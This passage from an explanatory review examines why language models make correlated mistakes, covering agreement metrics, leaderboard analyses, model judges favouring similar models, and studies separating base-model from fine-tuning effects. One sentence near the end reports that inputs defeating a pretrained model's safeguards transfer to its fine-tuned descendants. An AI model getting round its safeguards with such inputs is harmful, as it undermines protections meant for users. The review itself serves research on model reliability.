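Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Two checkers that are each right 90% of the time have a $c_{\text{exp}}$ of 0.82. If half of each checker's mistakes are on questions the other also gets wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.90 and $k$ is 0.44.

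Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues fix this with a measure called CAPA, which has the same form but uses the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the models give to each option $o$ of each question $x$ in a set $D$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x).$$

The models' agreement is the chance that they would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that put the same average probability on the right option as the real models do and divide the rest evenly among the wrong ones.

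All three measures correct for accuracy, but none removes the effect of the questions. If one wrong option is tempting, two unrelated models may both choose it. The format can also produce shared errors, since two models that both choose C when unsure will give many of the same wrong answers even if they have no knowledge gaps in common. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which people often read as a sign of missing knowledge. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended largely on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

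### Errors across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, runs one, and Stanford runs the other, Helm. The last three rows of the table give the change in agreement associated with each factor when the other factors in the analysis are held constant.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
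| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | mostly 10 | 4 |
| Agreement on errors expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement on errors | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict. On Helm, whether both models were accurate mattered about six times as much as whether they had the same developer. Accurate models may converge on similar knowledge, or the questions they still get wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

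Kim and colleagues counted models as having the "same architecture" if they run on the same class of code, even if their base weights differ. The class for Llama models also covers Falcon3, which another developer trained, and the Qwen class covers bases of several sizes with different weights. The 7.6 points are therefore an average over models that share a base and models that share only a design, and the effect of a common base could well be larger. The analysis also controls for differences in size. Since descendants of one base are usually the same size, this control may hide some of the effect of common ancestry.

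On Helm, Llama 3.1 70B and the vision model Llama 3.2 90B gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the vision model being built on the language model. Agreement this high is an extreme case, though, because a model that has mainly learned to handle images may differ little from its parent on text. Another pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, matched on 99.87% of their shared errors, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

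*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models that answer questions about images. The average error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. Here too, families do not correspond exactly to shared bases, since one family can include several sizes or models with different components. Most of the correlation found within families was also present between them. By the paper's estimate, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

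Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to pick its top quarter, about 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. That share was only somewhat higher when the firms used different models from a single company, but much higher when they all used the same model.

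### Capability and judging

If accurate models do converge, the problem will get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues tested this with 130 models from an open leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group, to reduce the influence of common ancestry. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. This fits the idea that developers' fine-tuning makes unrelated models more alike, though they did not test this directly.

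Shared mistakes also distort the scores that models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

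The two Qwen models differ in size and weights, so sharing a base cannot be the whole reason that a judge favours similar models. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct.

### Predicting shared failures from how models write

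Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether ordinary writing could reveal which models will fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much two responses $x$ and $y$ have in common by compressing them:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}},$$

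where $C$ is the length after compression and $xy$ is one response followed by the other. If the two contain similar patterns, the second adds little to the compressed length and the distance is small. To remove the effect of which characters each model uses, Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes in every response and subtracted the part of the distance that the shuffled text could predict. They call what is left a measure of "generative-process diversity". It can reflect a model's weights, its fine-tuning, its instructions or the way its text is sampled, so a small distance does not establish a common base.

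They then tested the same models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair, they took all the combinations of attempts in which at least one model was wrong, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They compared this rate, $R$, with the rate expected by chance:

$$R_{\text{exp}} = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}\,\bar{h}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{R - R_{\text{exp}}}{1 - R_{\text{exp}}}.$$

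Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates, and $\bar{h}$ is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models match each other on the same question. Unlike Kim and colleagues' one-third baseline, $\bar{h}$ accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. If both models are wrong 20% of the time and $\bar{h}$ is 0.5, then $R_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.056. An observed rate of 0.15 then gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.10.

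Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The average $\kappa$ fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for those with the least similar. It barely changed with differences in meaning, measured separately (0.141 and 0.139). After the researchers controlled for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between writing distance and shared failure was −0.216, with a 95% interval of −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the result was clear on only four when each was considered alone.

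The effect is consistent but small, and it depends on the shuffling step. Without shuffling, and controlling only for accuracy, greater compression distance was associated with slightly *more* shared failure (+0.101).

The correction also doesn't fully remove the effect of hard questions. Suppose two models never err on the easy half of a test and err independently on 40% of the hard half. Each is wrong 20% of the time overall, so under the formula both should be wrong on 4% of questions, but they are both wrong on 8%. With $\bar{h}$ at 0.5, $\kappa$ comes out at 0.07, although the models share nothing except which questions are hard for them. The difference in $\kappa$ between close and distant pairs is therefore more informative than whether both values are above zero.

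### Holding the base fixed

None of these studies separates the effect of the base from the effects of everything else that similar models share. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) come closer in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two bases, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu 2, using three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, both with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The model's bias score is the difference between its answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

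Models with the same base had more similar sets of scores. The average distance between them was 1.18, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Models with the same fine-tuning data were 1.24 apart on average, compared with 1.28 for models with different data. The base mattered more, as Itzhak and colleagues conclude, but models with the same base still differed a lot. A standard measure of how well the models separate into groups by base gave only 0.10, where 1 would be complete separation and 0 means that the groups overlap.

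One of their results concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, neither base model showed much of it: OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After fine-tuning on their original datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. The base seems to have influenced which way fine-tuning pushed the model, even though the bias was not visible beforehand. Testing a base model for a mistake may therefore not reveal whether its descendants will make it.

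The experiment is limited because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, and because Itzhak and colleagues trained small sets of added weights, which may preserve more of the base than full fine-tuning would. They did find the same grouping in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Two models with similar bias scores may still make different mistakes, since they can be equally prone to anchoring but on different questions. When the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of average scores, the base still mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but by a smaller margin.

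Models fine-tuned from the same base can behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

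All 100 models had the same base and the same fine-tuning data, yet some failed almost completely on a type of input that others mostly handled correctly. The training data probably allowed models to rely on either word overlap or word order, and small random differences determined which one each model used. BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models with broader fine-tuning may vary less. Still, the result shows that descendants of one base don't always fail on the same inputs.

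How much fine-tuning changes the base may also matter. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what happens when several decision-makers build on the same components. They measured how often every system fails the same person, relative to what independent failures would produce:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all systems fail})}{\prod_i \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}.$$

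If two prescription checkers each miss 10% of bad prescriptions, $H$ is 1 when their errors are independent, 4 when 4% of bad prescriptions get past both, and 10 when they always miss the same ones.

Sharing training data reliably raised $H$, but sharing a pretrained model did not always do so, which surprised the researchers. In experiments with CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, systems shared more failures when developers trained only a simple classifier on the unchanged model's activations than when they fine-tuned the model itself. This is consistent with shared failures coming partly from features that fine-tuning can change or put to different uses. But these systems performed different tasks, so the results may not carry over to two chat models answering the same question.

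Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also report that weaknesses in a base carry over to its descendants. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of four datasets and found that a base with a low error rate on one dataset often had a low error rate on another. But this mostly shows that better bases produce better descendants. The comparison uses average error rates, so it can't show whether two descendants of the same base fail on the same inputs.

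The evidence of inheritance is more direct for safeguards. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that inputs that defeat a pretrained model's safeguards carry over better to its own descendants than to descendants of other models. However, the pretrained models had already gone through safety training, which their descendants also inherit.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers could separate the causes of shared mistakes by fine-tuning each of several bases on each of several datasets, as Itzhak and colleagues did, and then comparing the models' answers question by question. For example, models with different bases and different data might choose the same wrong answer 45% of the time when both err on four-option questions. Chance would produce 33%, and tempting options, letter preferences and overlapping pretraining data could account for the other 12 points. If the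 rate were 50% for models that share only fine-tuning data and 60% for models that share only a base, sharing the data would add 5 points and sharing the base would add 15. Repeating each fine-tuning run with several seeds would show how much the resulting models differ by chance, which McCoy and colleagues found can be a great deal.

Almost any correlation between models' errors can look like a shared blind spot if it isn't compared with the correlation between unrelated models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions about real events, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently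 picked random probabilities between 20% and 80% would have errors that correlate at about 0.89. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence of a common cause inside the models.

Individual questions can reveal more than an overall rate. If most unrelated models answer a question correctly, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why others get it wrong. If descendants of one base give the same wrong answer to such a question after very different fine-tuning, even when the options are reordered, the mistake most likely comes from the base. If models with different bases make the same mistake after learning from the same examples, it more likely comes from the examples. Laubrock's work on authorship suggests that very little data can cause this.

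The remedy depends on what causes the shared mistake. A prescription checker with a different base could catch a mistake that comes from the base, and one with the same base but different fine-tuning could catch a mistake that comes from the fine-tuning data. If models from every lineage confuse the same two units because prescribers write them ambiguously, adding another language model will probably not help, but a pharmacist or a fixed rule about maximum doses might.
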